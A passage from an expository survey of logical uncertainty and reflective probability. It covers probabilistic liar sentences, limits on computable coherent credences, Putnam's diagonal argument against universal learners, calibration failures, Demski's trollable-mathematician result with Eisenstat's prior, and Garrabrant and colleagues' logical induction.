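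Bowen also doubts Caie's measure of accuracy, because it counts the effects that a credence has on the world. In an example from Greaves, Emily sees a child playing. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If x is 1, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and her expected squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If x is 0, she is wrong about the first child but can be certain that the other ten will come out, so her total error is only 1, and by this measure she should deny what she plainly sees. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply that we should judge a credence by how well it fits the world, not by what it causes. If they are right, the table doesn't support giving up coherence.

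Keeping coherence may also mean giving up less than Caie supposes. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even someone badly wrong about her own beliefs need not face a sure loss. A failure of introspection then looks more like ordinary ignorance about oneself than like irrationality.

### Suspending judgment

Bowen thinks any exact credence in λ will be unstable. An agent with a low credence can see that λ is true and should raise her credence, but then λ becomes false and she should lower it again. A real person might reasonably go back and forth like this as her evidence changes. An ideal agent knows how λ works from the start and ought to be able to settle on something.

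Her solution is for the agent to suspend judgment, which she represents with a set of credence functions instead of a single one. The set represents an attitude in its own right, not an exact credence that we can't identify. An agent with this attitude has no opinion on some comparisons, such as whether λ is at least as likely as a coin landing heads. Bowen regards this as a milder departure from coherence than Caie's, because each function in the set still obeys the axioms.

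Suspending judgment brings the liar back in a new form, which philosophers call a revenge problem. The agent's language can presumably describe suspended judgment too, so the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence R equivalent to "either I suspend judgment on R or my credence in R is below 1/2". If the agent suspends judgment on R, then R is true and the agent can work this out. Bowen accepts that suspending judgment won't help with such sentences. She proposes that it should be indeterminate what attitude the agent has. One can then write a sentence about indeterminate attitudes, to which she replies with a further level of indeterminacy, and so on. No level handles every liar sentence. An agent that suspends judgment also needs an extra rule for decisions, since it has no number to multiply the stakes by.

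### Leaving some probabilities open

Campbell-Moore's approach adapts Kripke's theory of truth. It evaluates sentences in stages, beginning with those that don't mention truth or probability, and assigns a probability only when earlier stages determine one.

Her example is an urn with 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a blue ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. The agent hears that it isn't, and so considers blue and red equally likely. The first stage settles which of these possibilities make "the ball is blue" true. The second settles that its probability is 1/2. The third settles that the agent is certain that the probability is 1/2. For λ, the process cannot start, because evaluating λ requires a probability for λ, which requires having evaluated λ.

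Some sentences have a range of probabilities rather than a single value. Suppose there are three equally likely possibilities, and a sentence is true in one, false in another and unevaluated in the third. Its probability is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the theory doesn't narrow it further. A pure liar sentence can have the whole range from 0 to 1.

Campbell-Moore can also keep a version of introspection by restating it with a truth predicate: if it is *true* that the probability of A is at least a, then the agent is certain that it is. "True" here applies only to what the stages have settled. For unsettled sentences like λ, the condition isn't met, so the principle doesn't apply and the contradiction doesn't arise.

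This handles sentences about coins and balls as it should, and it explains what is wrong with the liar instead of just blocking the argument. But it gives an agent no credence in λ, and "λ or not λ" never becomes true in the theory's own sense, even though the surrounding logic is classical. Campbell-Moore's complete set of axioms also relies on a rule that no actual reasoner could finish applying, because it requires proving a property separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end before concluding that every number has it.

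### Introspection with a small error

The remaining response keeps coherence and exact credences but weakens introspection very slightly. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed it at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of artificial intelligence. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents it as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language that can't contain its own truth predicate can still contain a symbol for its own "subjective probability" function.

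*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains the condition they impose. For any sentence A and any rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(A) < b) = 1.

If the agent's credence lies inside an open interval, the agent is certain that it does. The interval can be as narrow as we like, but the agent may still be unsure of the exact value. The converse cannot always hold, because if certainty about an interval guaranteed that the credence was strictly inside it, the liar λ₁ would produce a contradiction again.

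The condition forces P(λ) = 1/2. If P(λ) were above 1/2, the agent would be certain of that and would have to give λ a credence of 0. If P(λ) were below 1/2, it would have to give λ a credence of 1. With P(λ) = 1/2, the agent is certain that its credence in λ is between 0.499 and 0.501, and between 0.499999 and 0.500001, but it assigns only probability 1/2 to that credence being below 1/2. In general, a liar with threshold p gets a credence of p. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later gave a computable procedure whose credences converge to the same values.

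The condition narrows down the credence less for a sentence equivalent to the claim that one's credence in it is above 1/2. By the same reasoning, the credence must be 0, 1/2 or 1, but the condition alone doesn't determine which. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) grew out of an attempt to settle such cases with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

It is harder to show that the credences in all sentences can meet the condition together. Christiano and his co-authors do this with a fixed-point theorem due to Shizuo Kakutani. The altered version of Alice's promotion illustrates the idea. Her chance jumps from 1 to 0 at a credence of 1/2, so its graph misses the diagonal. Suppose that at exactly 1/2 she can't tell which side she is on, so any expectation from 0 to 1 is acceptable. This fills the gap with a vertical line, which the diagonal crosses at 1/2. Kakutani's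 theorem extends this to many dimensions. Each assignment of credences P′ corresponds to the set of coherent assignments that give credence 1 to every statement placing a sentence's credence in an open interval that contains its value under P′. The theorem guarantees that some assignment belongs to its own set, and that assignment describes its own credences correctly.

The imprecision seems a minor drawback, since people rarely need to know their own credences to infinitely many decimal places. The other drawbacks are more serious. Campbell-Moore points out that, for some property, the resulting agent is certain that some number has it, but for every n gives credence 0 to any of the numbers from 0 to n having it. This is like being sure that a bus will come, but also sure, for any number of days, that it won't come within that time.

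The agent also can't be certain of the general statement of its own reflection condition, because a contradiction would follow. Some researchers hoped that it could give the statement a small positive credence and learn more about itself by repeatedly conditioning on it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* rules this out by proving that a coherent agent that meets the condition must give a credence of 0 to the claim that it is coherent and meets a version of the condition stated in its own language. Some coherent agents are certain of this claim, but they don't meet the condition. Conditioning can't raise a credence of 0, whereas the doubter could raise her credence in B from 0.95 to 1 by reading a proof.

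Christiano and his co-authors suggest that Tarski's theorem arises, in a way, only because complete certainty requires infinite precision. That seems a fair explanation of the liar paradox, which a tiny error makes harmless. It fits the agent's assessment of itself less well, because there even a tiny credence is too much. Kakutani's theorem shows only that a suitable assignment of credences exists. It gives no algorithm for finding one, and no program could compute an assignment that is coherent over all of arithmetic.

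## What diagonal arguments rule out for computable credences

No program can calculate credences that are coherent over all of arithmetic, even for an agent that cannot describe itself. A coherent agent that is certain of PA's axioms must also be certain of every theorem. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that such an agent already knows the output of every program that halts, however long the run takes, because PA can prove each output by going through the run step by step.

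### From credences to a complete theory

Suppose a program could calculate such an agent's credence in any sentence of arithmetic, to any precision we asked for. We could then use it to write down a theory:

1. List all the sentences of arithmetic in some order, and start with an empty theory.
2. Take the next sentence, A. Calculate the agent's credence that A is true along with everything in the theory so far, and its credence that A is false and everything in the theory so far is true. Keep refining both figures until one of them is definitely above 0.
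3. If that is the first figure, add A to the theory. Otherwise add "not A". Then go back to step 2.

Step 2 always ends, because the two credences add up to the agent's credence in the theory so far, which is above 0. The theory never contradicts itself or PA, because the agent gives credence 0 to any combination of sentences that PA refutes. The theory is also complete, since it contains either A or "not A" for every sentence A. But it may contain false sentences. For example, PA can't refute "PA is inconsistent", so the agent may give that sentence a credence of 0.01, and the procedure may add it.

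J. Barkley Rosser's stronger form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out any program that produces a complete and consistent theory containing PA. If there were such a program, we could look up any sentence by running the program until it added either the sentence or its negation. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is provably equivalent to "the program adds the negation of D".

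- If the program adds "not D", PA can prove this by retracing the run. So PA can prove D, and the theory contradicts PA.
- If the program adds D, PA can prove that it doesn't add "not D". So PA can prove "not D", and again the theory contradicts PA.

The same reasoning shows that no program that always gives an answer can answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes. Logicians therefore call these two sets of sentences inseparable.

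An agent can't avoid the problem by being slightly less than certain of PA. The argument needs only Robinson arithmetic, a finite list of PA's theorems. If a program calculated coherent credences and gave the whole list a credence above 0, conditionalizing on the list would produce coherent credences that are still computable and give the list a credence of 1. The argument rules these out, so any program that calculates coherent credences must give Robinson arithmetic a credence of 0. Such programs exist, and one could, for example, give a credence of 1 to every law of logic and to the claim that 0 is the only number, but it would be useless for mathematics.

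### Rich languages and accessible probabilities

The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of inductive reasoning to use a language rich enough for science, and to have probabilities that a reasoner could in some sense get hold of. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine how these aims conflict. They begin with a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982. Its language contains arithmetic and some symbols for things people observe, as in "the 50th swan is white", and its numbers are always the ordinary natural numbers. The probabilities obey three conditions:

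1. A sentence has probability 1 if it is true however the observations turn out. This includes every truth of arithmetic.
2. The probabilities of incompatible sentences add up.
3. The probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it.

No formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that equal 1 for exactly the true arithmetical sentences. If one could, "A has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem forbids. This result is stronger than uncomputability, because arithmetic can define many functions that no program can compute.

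Gaifman and Snir knew this and proposed to call a probability function definable if a formula gives its values for simple observation sentences, such as "the 50th swan is white and the 51st is not", because those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the names of numbers. The objection seems right, since arithmetic was included so that more complicated hypotheses could have probabilities.

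Dropping the third condition, known as the Gaifman condition, doesn't help by itself. Mercier and colleagues prove that it follows from the other two if every object has a name, as every natural number does. They also prove that even if the first two conditions concern only what PA can prove, adding the third makes the agent certain of every truth of arithmetic. Take the sentence "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes". For any given even number, PA can prove whether it is such a sum. If there is an exception, PA can prove that there is, so the sentence has probability 1. If there is none, the probability of finding one between 0 and n is 0 for every n, so by the third condition the sentence has probability 0. Either way, the agent is certain of the right answer. The same reasoning extends step by step to sentences with more layers of "every" and "some", and so to every sentence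 of arithmetic.

The agent that introspects with a small error breaks the Gaifman condition, because it is sure that some number has a certain property but rules out every particular number. Any coherent agent that is certain of PA and has credences definable in arithmetic must also break the condition for some property, though perhaps less drastically.

Mercier and colleagues therefore give up the Gaifman condition and require only that theorems of PA have probability 1 and that probabilities add up for sentences that PA proves incompatible. Such credences can be defined in arithmetic by going through all the sentences in order and adding each one to a theory, unless PA and the earlier choices refute it, in which case its negation is added. Sentences in the theory get credence 1, and all others get 0. Conditioning can't change credences of 0 and 1, but it can change the intermediate credences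 given by a weighted mixture of several such theories. For example, suppose three theories have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two contain "the first swan is white", and only the first contains "the second swan is white". On learning that the first swan is white, the agent raises its credence that the second is white from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

A program can't build these theories directly, because it can't determine in general whether a refutation exists. It can proceed as if there is none and backtrack if it finds one. Its answer about any sentence eventually stops changing, but the program can't determine when that has happened. Mercier and colleagues prove that their framework allows nothing better, because computable credences would again yield a complete theory. They think that credences a program can reach only in the limit are no more use to finite reasoners than undefinable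 ones. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they often know how quickly the error shrinks. No program could compute such a rate here, because the credences would then be computable.

Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that an agent be certain of C given both A and "A implies C". This requirement is close to Garber's condition.

### A sequence for every forecaster

Putnam had used a diagonal argument much earlier, against Carnap's attempt to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. As Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains, Putnam took the aim to be a machine that could learn any pattern. He thought that such a machine should satisfy two requirements:

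1. A program can calculate its forecasts.
2. If the data follow any computable pattern, its credence in the next term of the pattern eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there.

For any computable method of forecasting a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence in which the method never gives the actual next term a probability above 1/2. We make each term 1 if the method's forecast of a 1 is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

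One of Carnap's methods, for example, adds one imaginary 0 and one imaginary 1 to the sample. The probability it assigns to the next term being 1 is therefore the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of terms so far plus two.

| Term | Forecast of a 1 | Actual term | Credence the method gave to the actual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Second | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
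| Third | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Fourth | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Fifth | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The sequence alternates forever, which is an easy pattern to spot, but the method never gives the actual term a credence above 1/2. Always assigning 1/2, regardless of the data, would give a smaller squared error.

A more sophisticated method could detect the alternation, but the sequence built against it would then be different. If it assigned credence 0.1 to a 1 after the terms 0, 1, 0, 1, the fifth term would be 1. Every computable method has a sequence that it forecasts badly, and this sequence is computable because a program can run the method and output the opposite of each forecast.

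Carnap replied that his published methods took no account of the order of the observations, and that he wanted to learn only laws in which each term depends on a fixed number of terms just before it. He thought no physicist would take seriously a law like "the prime-numbered positions are red". Putnam answered that scientists could establish such a law if it were true. Carnap's restriction does not answer the objection to the method in the table, since "each term differs from the last" is a law of the kind he accepted. But it does help defend a method that learns all such laws, because the sequence that defeats that method must be more complicated than those laws allow.

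Putnam thought that scientists escape the argument because they propose theories. They can use the first theory on their list that fits the data, and if the true one is ever proposed, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this is no advantage over Bayesian methods. If a program generates the list, the whole procedure is a computable forecaster with a diagonal sequence of its own. If we leave the list open, we have described a general approach, and a Bayesian can leave her list of hypotheses open too.

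Solomonoff induction satisfies the second requirement by giving some weight to every computable hypothesis, but it isn't computable. A program can compute better and better lower bounds for the probability of each finite sequence, but it can't determine how close they are. Sterkenburg argues that Putnam's argument still applies to the method's forecasts. This weaker kind of computability might seem to block the argument, because a program that has only lower bounds can't always determine whether a probability is below 1/2. But to forecast the next term, the method divides one of these probabilities by another, and a ratio of two lower bounds needn't be a lower bound. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a generalised version of the argument.

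The diagonal sequence resembles the probabilistic liar, but no sentence here refers to itself, and the method needs no symbol for its own credences. Each term is a 0 or 1 that depends on the method's forecast from earlier terms, so anyone else who knows the method can predict the sequence perfectly. A coherent agent with perfect introspection can't have any credence in λ, but the method has a definite forecast at every step. The method in the table, for example, gives the fourth term a credence of 2/5, though it turns out to be badly calibrated.

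### Certainty about one's own calibration

Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. If she gives rain a probability of 0.3 on infinitely many days, she is certain that it will rain on 30% of them in the long run.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no forecaster can be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Suppose that whenever the forecast is a, the chance of rain is a + 1/2 if a is at most 1/2, and 1 − a otherwise. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.3, and on about 10% of those with a forecast of 0.9. No forecast matches the chance it produces, as in the altered version of Alice's promotion.

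The rule from the five-term example also defeats calibration, without any randomness. If it snows exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, then it snows on every day with a low forecast and on none of the others. This holds for every forecaster, computable or not. In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot imagines two players who take turns extending the weather record by as many days as they like. One wants the forecaster to end up calibrated and the other wants to prevent it. On each turn, the second player can apply the rule until the average error is at least 1/4 on either the low-forecast days or the high-forecast days. Whatever the first player does, the two averages therefore do not both converge to zero. This means that forecasters fail on typical sequences, in the topological sense of "typical".

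Belot finds it troubling that Bayesians give probability 0 to this typical failure. But "typical" in the topologists' sense doesn't mean "likely", and real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, so a meteorologist can reasonably ignore the problem. A mathematical agent has more reason to worry, because if a program makes the forecasts, each term of the sequence that defeats it is a fact of arithmetic that PA can prove.

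Forecasters can do better by randomising. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that calibration is then almost certain, and *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes a version that uses only slight random rounding. For example, a forecaster might toss a coin to decide whether to round a forecast near 1/2 to 0.49 or 0.51. An opponent who must fix the weather before the toss can no longer exploit which side of 1/2 her forecast is on. The rounding doesn't help if the opponent sees the rounded forecast before fixing the weather.

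### Misleading an agent with true theorems

If no program can be certain of all of PA's theorems in advance, perhaps an agent could learn them one at a time by conditionalizing. An agent with only Boolean omniscience can start with doubts about theorems and condition on each one as someone proves it. A coherent agent that is certain of PA can condition on an undecided sentence, such as "PA is consistent", but *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) notes that this doesn't describe how people learn from proofs.

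Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that this goes wrong under quite mild conditions:

1. A program can calculate the agent's credence in every sentence of arithmetic.
2. The credences obey the probability axioms, with certainty required only about tautologies.
3. No theorem of PA has credence 0.
4. The agent's credence in some sentence x is strictly between 0 and 1.

Someone who shows the agent only theorems of PA can then push its credence in x as close to 0 or 1 as she likes. Demski calls such an agent "trollable" and credits this version of the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

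The proof begins by finding a theorem t to which the agent gives a credence of at most 1/2 on the supposition that x is true. There must be one. Otherwise every theorem would have a credence above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have a credence below 1/2, since its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences by calculating these credences, which is impossible. (If the program can only approximate them, the argument still works with a figure slightly above 1/2.)

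Since t is a theorem, "if x then t" is a theorem as well. The troll shows the agent this second theorem but not t. Suppose the agent's credences are:

| | t is true | t is false |
|---|---|---|
| x is true | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| x is false | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The agent learns that x can't be true if t is false, so it crosses out the 0.3 in the top right cell. Its credence in x falls from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. In general, the troll removes at least half of the credence in x and none of the credence in "not x", so the odds in favour of x fall by at least half.

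As long as the credence in x is above 0, the new credences still meet the conditions, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the process. If the odds of x start at 1 to 1 and halve each time, they will be 1 to 1,024 after ten rounds. To raise the credence in x instead, the troll does the same thing to "not x", using theorems of the form "if not x then t". If the agent gives a credence above 0 to every sentence that PA can't refute, its credence in an undecided x never reaches 0 or 1, and the swings can continue forever.

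Each step is sensible on its own. The Banach–Tarski theorem states that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. People who find this incredible may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. In Demski's case, though, the surprising consequence is true whether or not x is. If the troll then proved t, the agent would cross out the right-hand column and its credence in x would be 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The order in which the agent learns a fixed set of theorems doesn't affect its final credence, but there are always more theorems, and the troll chooses which come next.

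Demski also considers an agent that conditions on "t is provable" instead of t, and that knows some provability logic, including that whatever PA proves is true. The troll can lower this agent's credence in x if the agent's credence that PA doesn't refute x is strictly between 0 and 1, and can raise it if the agent's credence that PA proves x is in that range. Given any sequence of theorems, the troll can insert others so that the agent's credence in some sentence never converges.

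The same method can also make an agent nearly certain of a falsehood that someone later refutes, so the problem isn't limited to sentences that PA never decides. Demski's main concern is that agents may mislead themselves, even without a malicious troll, by looking at proofs in an unlucky order.

### Eisenstat's prior

One diagnosis is that the agent ignores where its evidence comes from. If someone picks out blue balls from a pit to show you, you shouldn't draw the same conclusion about the pit as if she had picked balls at random. Conditionalization already requires an agent to update on everything it has learned, and an agent that sees a proof of t learns both t and that t was the next thing to be proved.

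Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that uses this extra information. The agent assigns each sentence a fixed positive chance, with the chances summing to 1. It assumes that nature announces the theorems it sees, drawing each one at random according to these chances and skipping any sentence that truth tables show to be inconsistent with earlier announcements. The agent's credence in x is the probability that nature will eventually announce x. If the seventh theorem it sees is t, the agent conditions on "the seventh announcement is t".

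This limits how far the troll can move the agent's credence. Until the announcements settle x, nature could announce x next at any point, so the agent's credence in x can't fall below the chance assigned to x. Similarly, it can't rise above 1 minus the chance assigned to "not x". If both chances are 0.01, the credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99 whatever the troll does.

We can see how this works by trying the troll's method. Suppose x and "not x" each have a chance of 0.01, t and "not t" each have a chance of 0.03, and no other sentence matters. The agent's credence in x starts at 1/2. After nature announces "if x then t", the agent considers which of the four sentences will come next. If it is x, then x is true. If it is "not x" or "not t", then x is false. If it is t, x is back to an even chance. The agent's new credence in x is therefore

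(0.01 + 0.03 × 1/2) / 0.08 ≈ 0.31

The troll can lower it further with other theorems, but the chances of all sentences add up to only 1, so the total effect is limited.

The agent's credences also converge as it sees more theorems, and the limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. If nature announces every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent and assigns probability 1 to each of them. A program can calculate the agent's credences at any stage to any accuracy, but it can't calculate the limit, since that would again give us a complete theory. Demski's earlier result doesn't apply because the agent conditions on the position of each theorem as well as its content.

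Eisenstat's prior puts only weak bounds on most credences. At most 100 sentences can have a chance of 0.01 or more of being drawn, so the guaranteed range for the credence in any other sentence is even wider than 0.01 to 0.99. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that the credence in almost every sentence can therefore still swing widely. The prior also leaves the agent rather naive, since after a thousand suspiciously chosen theorems it still expects the next announcement to be a random draw. The agent still needs Boolean omniscience to decide which sentences nature must skip.

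*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* proposes that the agent learn what kinds of sentence nature announces. The agent would keep a pool of programs that each accept or reject possible sequences of announcements, and discard any program that rejected the actual sequence or took too long. According to an update to the proposal, a program can fit everything so far and then reject both a sentence and its negation. The agent would then have to expect even a program that looks correct to fail at some point.

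### Learning logic by conditionalizing

Despite these results, the doubter can still learn about B by conditionalization. Her table for K, B and "K implies B" has eight rows, and anything she learns about these three sentences changes her credences only if it rules out at least one row. So a troll who showed her only theorems about these sentences could change her credences at most seven times. Once she sees that K implies B, her credence in B is 1 and no further theorem can lower it. Before then, she should account for how the person showing her theorems chose them.

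Choosing an update rule is harder for an agent with credences about all of arithmetic. If it conditions on theorems without considering their source, anyone who knows its prior can mislead it. If it uses another rule, its current credences may lead it to expect better results from conditionalizing, and it may want to rewrite itself to do so, even if this makes it easier to manipulate. With Eisenstat's prior, an agent can conditionalize and still resist the worst manipulation, but only by adopting a crude theory of which proofs it will see.

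*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues more generally that an agent that is part of the world has to learn partly through updates that aren't Bayesian. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts with complete hypotheses about the world and discards those that don't fit the evidence, but such an agent is too small to store even one complete hypothesis in full detail. The paper also lists combining logic with probability among the open problems for these agents.

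## Logical induction

Logical induction is a way of assigning credences to mathematical sentences and revising them day by day without conditionalizing on theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016 by weakening the Dutch book standard. Under the usual standard, a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that an agent doesn't can guarantee the agent a loss, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. Under the weaker standard, an agent fails only if a bookmaker with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount from it while risking a limited amount.

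### Theorems, prices and traders

The theorems come from a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of them. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. For the doubter's case, we assume the program works from K, the axioms of probability together with the arithmetic that the proof of B uses.

Each day, the agent posts its credence in every sentence as a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent has to buy or sell shares at the posted price. Posting prices separates what the agent already thinks from what it could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count the ones in a much longer sum to know whether it is even.

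A trader is a program that places orders each day after looking at the prices. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price changes an order only slightly. For example, a trader might compare the prices of A and "not not A", then buy the cheaper one and sell the other, both in proportion to the gap. If A costs 60 cents and "not not A" costs 65 cents, it buys 0.05 shares of A and sells 0.05 shares of "not not A". The payoffs cancel out whether or not A is true, and the trader keeps a quarter of a cent. If the gap stayed at 5 cents forever, the trader's profit would grow without limit.

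Many shares have no settled value yet, so a trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of true and false to sentences that respects the truth tables and makes all the listed theorems true. Each assignment gives the trader's shares and cash a definite total value. A trader exploits the agent if these totals, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is an agent whose prices no efficient trader exploits.

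Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem appears on the list on day 10. By then the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares, and until that day the list didn't rule out that they were worthless. Each share is now worth $1, and every later purchase adds a certain gain of 50 cents. The trader exploits the agent because it never risked more than $4.50 and its gains have no limit.

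A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of C at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or C" appears on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of A and C true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

The theory therefore values bets according to the truth tables, but the agent's prices can violate them on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which an agent that hasn't yet learned how "and" works prices A at 0.01 and "A and C" at 0.12. Its credence in "A and C" given A would be 1,200%, so they cap such ratios at 1. An inductor doesn't need the Boolean omniscience that Garber's theory requires, although its prices must conform to the truth tables in the long run.

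### How the algorithm finds prices

The traders' orders depend on today's prices, and the prices depend on the orders, because the agent has to choose prices that the traders can't profit from. The algorithm resolves this circular dependence by looking for prices at which the orders balance.

Take two traders and one sentence, B. At a price of p, one trader orders 0.9 − p shares and the other orders 2 × (0.6 − p), where a negative order is a sale:

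| Price of B | First trader | Second trader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Buys 0.4 | Buys 0.2 | Buys 0.6 |
| 0.7 | Buys 0.2 | Sells 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Buys 0.1 | Sells 0.4 | Sells 0.3 |

At 0.7 the traders are in effect betting against each other, and the agent neither gains nor loses whether B is true or false. Such a price must exist whenever the total is positive at one price and negative at another, because a continuous quantity can't change sign without passing through zero. If the traders want to buy at every price, the agent can charge $1, and nobody can profit by paying $1 for a share that pays at most $1.

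With many sentences, the agent needs prices that all balance at once, which form a fixed point like those in Kakutani's theorem. An approximate fixed point is enough if the agent's total loss from the remaining errors stays bounded over all days.

Garrabrant and colleagues combine the infinitely many efficient traders into a single "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day, and choose prices that protect the agent against it. These prices protect the agent against each individual trader only if the algorithm also limits how much each one can lose. Otherwise, a trader that lost $1 a day could hide the gains of another that made $1 a day, since their total would always be 0. If the losing trader has a budget of $100, it can do this for only 100 days. Because new traders keep joining, the budgets must also add up to a finite total.

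### The price of B

The numbers in this history of B's price are invented, because the theory determines only where the price ends up.

| Day | What has happened | Price of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The algorithm has not yet reached B | 0 |
| 20 | Traders that buy textbook identities have started to buy B | 0.60 |
| 60 | Other traders, which have profited from errors in textbooks, sell B | 0.45 |
| 100 | B appears on the list of theorems | 0.83 |
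| 200 | Traders have been buying B every day since | 0.99 |

On any given day, the algorithm gives a price above 0 to only finitely many sentences, so B's price may start at 0. An agent that conditionalizes could never raise its credence in B from 0. For an inductor, a price of 0 can mean only that the algorithm hasn't reached the sentence yet, and the price can be 0.6 a few weeks later.

The price can rise before a proof exists because some traders recognise patterns. Suppose a program quickly writes out a sequence of identities without proving them, and all of them are theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth identity on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If infinitely many of the identities cost 90 cents or less on their day, a trader could buy one, wait for its proof, collect $1 and start again. It would never risk more than 90 cents and would gain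 at least 10 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved formulas kept turning out to be right. But the result allows finitely many exceptions, and B could be one of them.

When B appears on the list, the value of the traders' shares changes because assignments that make B false no longer count. A trader that buys one share a day at 0.83 now gains 17 cents a day for certain. If the price stayed at 0.83, the trader's winnings would grow without limit, so the algorithm has to raise the price, though no step in it replaces 0.83 with 1.

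The price must also approach 1 fairly quickly in the end. From day 100 onwards, the trader's total gain is the sum of the amounts by which each day's price falls short of 1. The trader can't lose money, so this sum must be finite. If the price on day n were 1 − 1/n, it would tend to 1, but the trader would still make about $9 by day one million, and its gain would eventually exceed any limit. A price of 1 − 1/n² would keep the sum finite.

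The price therefore converges to 1, as it does for every theorem of K if K is consistent. An agent that conditionalized on B would have raised its credence in B to 1 on day 100 and rescaled its other credences. The inductor also discards the assignments in which B is false, much as the doubter crossed out a column of her table, but it has no credences in whole assignments, so it has nothing to rescale. The prices of other sentences change only when traders find it profitable to buy or sell them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, admit that this way of updating is "not very transparent" and that a more principled account of the individual steps may exist.

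Trading pressure also makes the price of every sentence converge, including sentences that K neither proves nor refutes. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could gain 20 cents on each swing by buying low and selling high. An inductor's prices therefore can't swing forever as the credences of Demski's trollable agents do, whichever computable process lists the theorems. The limit for an undecidable sentence is strictly between 0 and 1, and the limits of all the prices are coherent. Each day's prices are computable, although the limits can't be.

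### Patterns that traders enforce

An inductor can assign sensible credences to the outputs of computations that nobody has finished. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and K can prove this for each input separately. Then the sum of the day-n prices of the three possible outputs for input n tends to 1 as n grows. If the prices added up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each output for $1.10 and later pay out only $1.

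Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability a logical inductor assigns to a distant digit of π being a 7 tends to 0.1, provided that no efficient method can pick out places where 7s appear more or less often than one time in ten.

Calibration is harder to guarantee. Suppose one distant digit of π determines whether a single sentence is true, the next determines a block of 10 sentences, the next a block of 100, and so on. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each sentence a credence of 1/2. But if the block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, nearly all the sentences she has given a credence of 1/2 so far will be true, and after the next block, nearly all of the total may be false. An inductor is calibrated in the long run on sequences where the frequency of true sentences converges. Otherwise, it may look well calibrated only from time to time.

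### Conditionalizing on a verdict

An inductor can still use conditional credences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning each day's prices on a given sentence gives an inductor for the theory with that sentence added. Suppose the sentence is "the proof checker returned 'invalid'" and B's price given this verdict is 1/6 on day 60. The verdict doesn't contradict K, and K together with the verdict still proves B, so the conditional price of B also tends to 1, although the checker's mistake can keep it low for a long time.

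This also defines the doubter's credence that the checker returns "valid" if B is false. While "not B" has a price above 0, that credence is the price of "valid and not B" divided by the price of "not B". Once the proof appears, both prices tend to 0 and their ratio may no longer mean much. Garrabrant and colleagues call an inductor's handling of contradictory suppositions interesting but unclear.

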